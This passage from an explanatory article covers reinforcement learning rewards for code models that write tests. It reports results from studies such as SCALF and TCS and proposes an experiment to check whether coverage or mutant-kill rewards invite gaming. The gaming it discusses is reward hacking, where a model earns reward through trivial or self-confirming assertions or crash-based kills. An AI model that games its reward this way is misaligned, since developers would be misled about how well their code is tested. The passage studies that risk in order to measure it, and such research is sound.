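### Real bugs and a model's own mistakes

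Gan and colleagues also tested their models on 30 bugs from BugsInPy, a collection of past bugs in open-source Python projects. None of these bugs appeared in training, which used faulty programs submitted to programming competitions.

| Model | Correct output | Input exposes the bug | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Plain GRPO | 18 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
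| SCALF | 20 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

Both trained models did better than the untrained one, so there is no sign of a Goodhart effect. Most of plain GRPO's improvement was in predicting the correct output. The sample is tiny. The researchers gave the models the buggy code and the surrounding code needed to understand it, and rewarded tests for exposing human mistakes, which are probably closer to real bugs than a mutation tool's edits.

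*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a reward for passing with one that also requires tests to detect faults. Its method, TCS, trains a model to write both programs and tests. In the first stage, a test earns a reward if it passes on the reference implementation and isn't copied from the problem's examples. In the second, it must also fail on a wrong program that the model wrote.

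They trained one 7-billion-parameter model with the first reward throughout and another with both stages. Each wrote 16 programs for each of 1,000 competition problems and then chose one. The table shows how often the choice was correct:

| Reward for tests | One program, no selection | Selection with a public test | Selection with the public test and the model's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing only | 24.2% | 35.8% | 36.7% |
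| Passing, then detecting faults | 24.1% | 36.3% | 39.4% |

The two models were about equally good at writing programs. But the first model's own tests added only 0.9 points to selection accuracy, while the second model's added 3.1. This suggests that a reward for passing alone produces tests less useful for telling right programs from wrong ones.

The comparison has no untrained model, so it doesn't show that the reward made the tests worse than before training. Xu and colleagues say that rewarding only correct tests leads to trivial ones, but they don't count trivial assertions. The second model also had an advantage, because it was rewarded for detecting the same kind of mistake it had to find in the selection task.

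A graph of both the rewarded score and the detection of independent faults during training would be more direct evidence than any of these comparisons. The papers on Ockhamareto, MIST-RL, SCALF and TCS don't contain one. Gan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues plot training scores, but without an independent measure.

### A decisive experiment

Researchers could settle the question by training the same model with three rewards: coverage, mutant kills, and an equal mix of the two. They would use the same functions, prompts and number of steps for each reward, and count coverage and kills only from tests that pass on the reference implementation. PyTester's comparison of rewards came close to this design, but it had only one run per reward and did not include a reward for kills.

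Five runs per reward would give some idea of how much the results vary. This seems feasible. Training the smallest Ockhamareto model took 144 GPU-hours (18 hours on eight GPUs), so 15 similar runs would take about 2,160 GPU-hours. Huang and colleagues used about 15,000 for their whole project.

The researchers would save several checkpoints from each run, including the untrained model, and score them all on new functions of the same kind as the training data:

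| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The rewarded score, calculated as in training | Did training work? |
| Mutants made with unseen operators | Did the model learn only the tool's usual edits? |
| Real bugs | Do the tests find mistakes that programmers make? |
| Mutant kills after removing the assertions | Do the kills depend on crashes? |
| Blind review | Are the assertions trivial or self-confirming? |

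For example, training on `fee` could use mutants that change its arithmetic and comparisons, while the unseen operators force a condition to be true. Forcing `if member` to be true gives everybody the discount. The strong suite kills all five killable mutants in the original pool but misses this fault, which `assert fee(5, False) == 5` catches.

For the blind review, programmers would see tests from all the checkpoints in random order, without knowing which model or reward produced them. They would mark each assertion as exact, partial or trivial. Two programmers would judge each test so that the researchers could measure how often the two agree.

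Real bugs will probably be the hardest part of the experiment to arrange. With only 30 bugs, one extra detection changes the detection rate by 3.3 percentage points, so the experiment would need several hundred. The bugs should also come from functions like those in training, to avoid the problem with CodeContests.

The researchers should report the share of passing tests separately and repeat the fault measurements using only the functions for which every checkpoint wrote a passing suite. Otherwise, a model that learned to write more tests that run could look better at finding faults even if its assertions became weaker.

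If coverage is as easy to game as its critics expect, models trained on it should reach high coverage but detect fewer real bugs than the untrained model, and reviewers should find more trivial assertions in later checkpoints. Models rewarded for killing mutants might show a smaller gap between score and bug detection, and their scores might rise faster on familiar mutants than on unseen ones. If models trained on the mixed reward detected fewer bugs than those trained on kills alone, that would support Huang and colleagues' decision to give coverage no weight. If all the measures rose together under every reward, that would be evidence against a Goodhart effect, at least for that amount of training.

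Some runs should therefore continue well past the usual stopping point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on learned preference scores, true quality rose before it fell, so a short run could end before any decline began. Researchers should also publish results for every checkpoint, because reporting only the best one would hide a later fall.
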